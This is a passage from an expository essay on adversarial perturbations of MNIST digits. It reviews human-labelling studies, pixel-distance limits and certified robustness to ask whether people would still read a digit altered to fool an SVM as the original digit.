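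Pixel distance can even rank a digit that is still readable as farther from the original than one that now looks like a different digit. The same 3 printed at half ink strength is obviously a 3, but its L1 distance from the original is 5.5, while the 9 is only 1 away. The order is the same under L2, with distances of about 1.66 and 1.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of another digit. They prove that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With one labelled example of each digit, it could be used to classify any new image, because the image would be closest to the example of its own digit. A simple pixel formula is therefore unlikely to replace human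 readers.

They also print a real MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its pixels change. The 2013 budget could completely fill or erase about that many pixels, so a budget of this size does not guarantee that a 3 remains a 3. The 2013 attack may still have left its 3 readable, because it changed pixels according to the SVM's weights and did not aim to draw the strokes of a 5.

### Digits altered to fool a neural network

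The closest thing to a test of the 2013 image comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), whose attack targeted a neural network. The attack raises two pixels at a time to full brightness until the network classifies the image as the wrong digit chosen by the attacker. It succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the successful attacks changed an average of 32 pixels.

In the study, 349 people recruited online also judged whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They read 90% correctly when the attack had changed fewer than about 112 pixels (14.29% of the image), and 71% when it had changed more. When the attack erased pixels completely instead of filling them in, they read 90.5% correctly. When it changed each pixel by at most 0.7, they did about as well as on the originals.

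This is fairly good evidence that people can still read a digit after a large visible change. Filling in 112 blank pixels is a change of L1 size 112, nearly six times the 2013 limit, so it is plausible that most people would still read the λ = 0 image as a 3. But the network attack changes scattered pixels, while an attack on a linear SVM adds a little of the average 7, which may do more to make the image look like an actual 7.

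The 2015 paper overstates its result when it concludes that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". The participants only had to name the digit. Pixels that change from black to white are hard to miss, and the answers show that people could still read the digits despite these changes.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found signs that people get some information from the altered pixels. They showed 200 people 100 digits altered by the same attack and asked which digit, other than the original, the machine had labelled each one as. Of the participants, 89% picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict, and so did the group as a whole for 73% of the images. Agreement above chance can still be weak, though, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial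 images was weak and fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer. Zhou and Firestone's participants also did not have to misread a digit to pick the machine's label, since someone can see a clear 4 and still notice a few specks that hint at a 7.

### Digits altered to fool people

Tramèr and colleagues reversed the usual attack. They tried to change which digit people see while staying within pixel distances that researchers commonly treat as harmless. When this works, a classifier that keeps its original answer is wrong, even though it looks robust.

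The researchers started from 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits and picked the closest match. One version of the attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. For this version, the program grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and tried every combination of clusters. A model trained to generate digits then helped pick the combination that looked most like a real digit, which halved the number of changed pixels on average. The other version limits the L∞ size of the change to 0.3 or 0.4, and the program blended the original with an image of another digit as far as that limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

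Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit different from the original.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| Few pixels (25.9 on average when successful) | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
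| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

Careless labelling cannot explain these results. All the participants gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. Some of the altered digits became ambiguous instead of changing class. In the few-pixel version, 34 kept their original reading and 18 had no 70% majority for any digit. (With the 55 successes this makes 107 out of 100, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.)

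Changing about 26 well-chosen pixels was enough to alter what people saw. In the 2015 study, people could usually still read the digit after up to 112 pixels were changed to fool a network. The number of changed pixels therefore predicts very little about whether people can read a digit unless one also knows where those pixels are.

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 can make an added stroke much more prominent, which helps explain the jump from 26% to 88% for the hand-altered digits. An attacker can make the new stroke as bright as the limit and dim the old strokes by the same amount. At 0.3, the new stroke has a brightness of 0.3 against 0.7 for the old ones, so it is less than half as bright. At 0.4 it is two thirds as bright, and at 0.5 they are equally bright. A limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into a uniform grey square, so limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are already close to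 the point where the limit rules out nothing important.

### What this means for a fixed pixel limit

These percentages show that a limit of 0.3 does not guarantee that people will still read a digit correctly, since at least a fifth of the digits can be turned into another digit within that limit. They are lower bounds, because a better program or a more patient editor might have changed more digits. They don't estimate how often an ordinary attack on an SVM stops people from reading a digit correctly, because Tramèr and colleagues deliberately looked for changes that people would notice, while an SVM attack is designed to lower g.

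This affects some earlier attacks on digits, which changed pixels by 0.25 or 0.3. Someone would have to look at the images before counting every changed answer at that size as the classifier's mistake. Ranzato and Zanella's certificates for SVMs are less affected because they cover changes of only up to 0.03 per pixel, at which a new stroke would be about 3% as bright as the old ones.

Larger certificates can be misleading. Tramèr and colleagues tested a neural network with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human readers only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is valid,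 but it guarantees that the network keeps its answer, and for many of these images the network should change its answer.

Training a model to withstand changes can cause the same problem. Among the digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new reading 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. These results come from neural networks, but the argument also applies to SVMs, because an SVM that had to withstand every change of 0.4 would have to ignore strokes that people use to tell digits apart.

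### Are people immune to small changes?

Researchers usually assume that changes too faint to notice don't affect human readers, but some experiments with photographs cast doubt on this. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that altered photographs which fool many vision models also influence the answers of people with limited time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle changes influence people. Tramèr and colleagues write that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed that changes of 25 grey levels per pixel can reliably mislead people about the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

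Small changes to an image can influence some people's answers, but this effect is far weaker than the effect on the SVM. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes holding people to the same standard as machines, so that a small change would have to make them see, say, a picture of bananas as a crocodile, or as any other class chosen in advance. A slight shift in hurried guesses about photographs falls far short of that standard, and it gives little reason to think that someone with plenty of time would misread a handwritten 3. But it does mean that the claim that a change affects nobody needs its own evidence, even if nobody would notice the change.

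### The missing experiment

There appears to be no study, from the early years or from 2025 and 2026, in which people read digits altered to fool an SVM. The closest recent one is *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), which used neural networks to generate about 20,000 digit images meant to be hard to classify. It asked 400 people "What number is this image?" and recorded the distribution of their answers, which is needed to detect ambiguity. The experimenters excluded 154 participants based on check questions. The remaining 116,715 answers come to about six per image, which is enough to find patterns across thousands of images but not to say much about any single one.

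Testing the 2013 attack would take far less effort. The script that Corona and colleagues describe could supply the altered 3s. Someone could mix a few dozen of them with ordinary digits, show each one without its original, and let people answer 0 to 9 or "not a digit". With forty readers per image, the same number that Tramèr and colleagues recruited in total, it would be fairly clear which altered 3s people still read as 3s.
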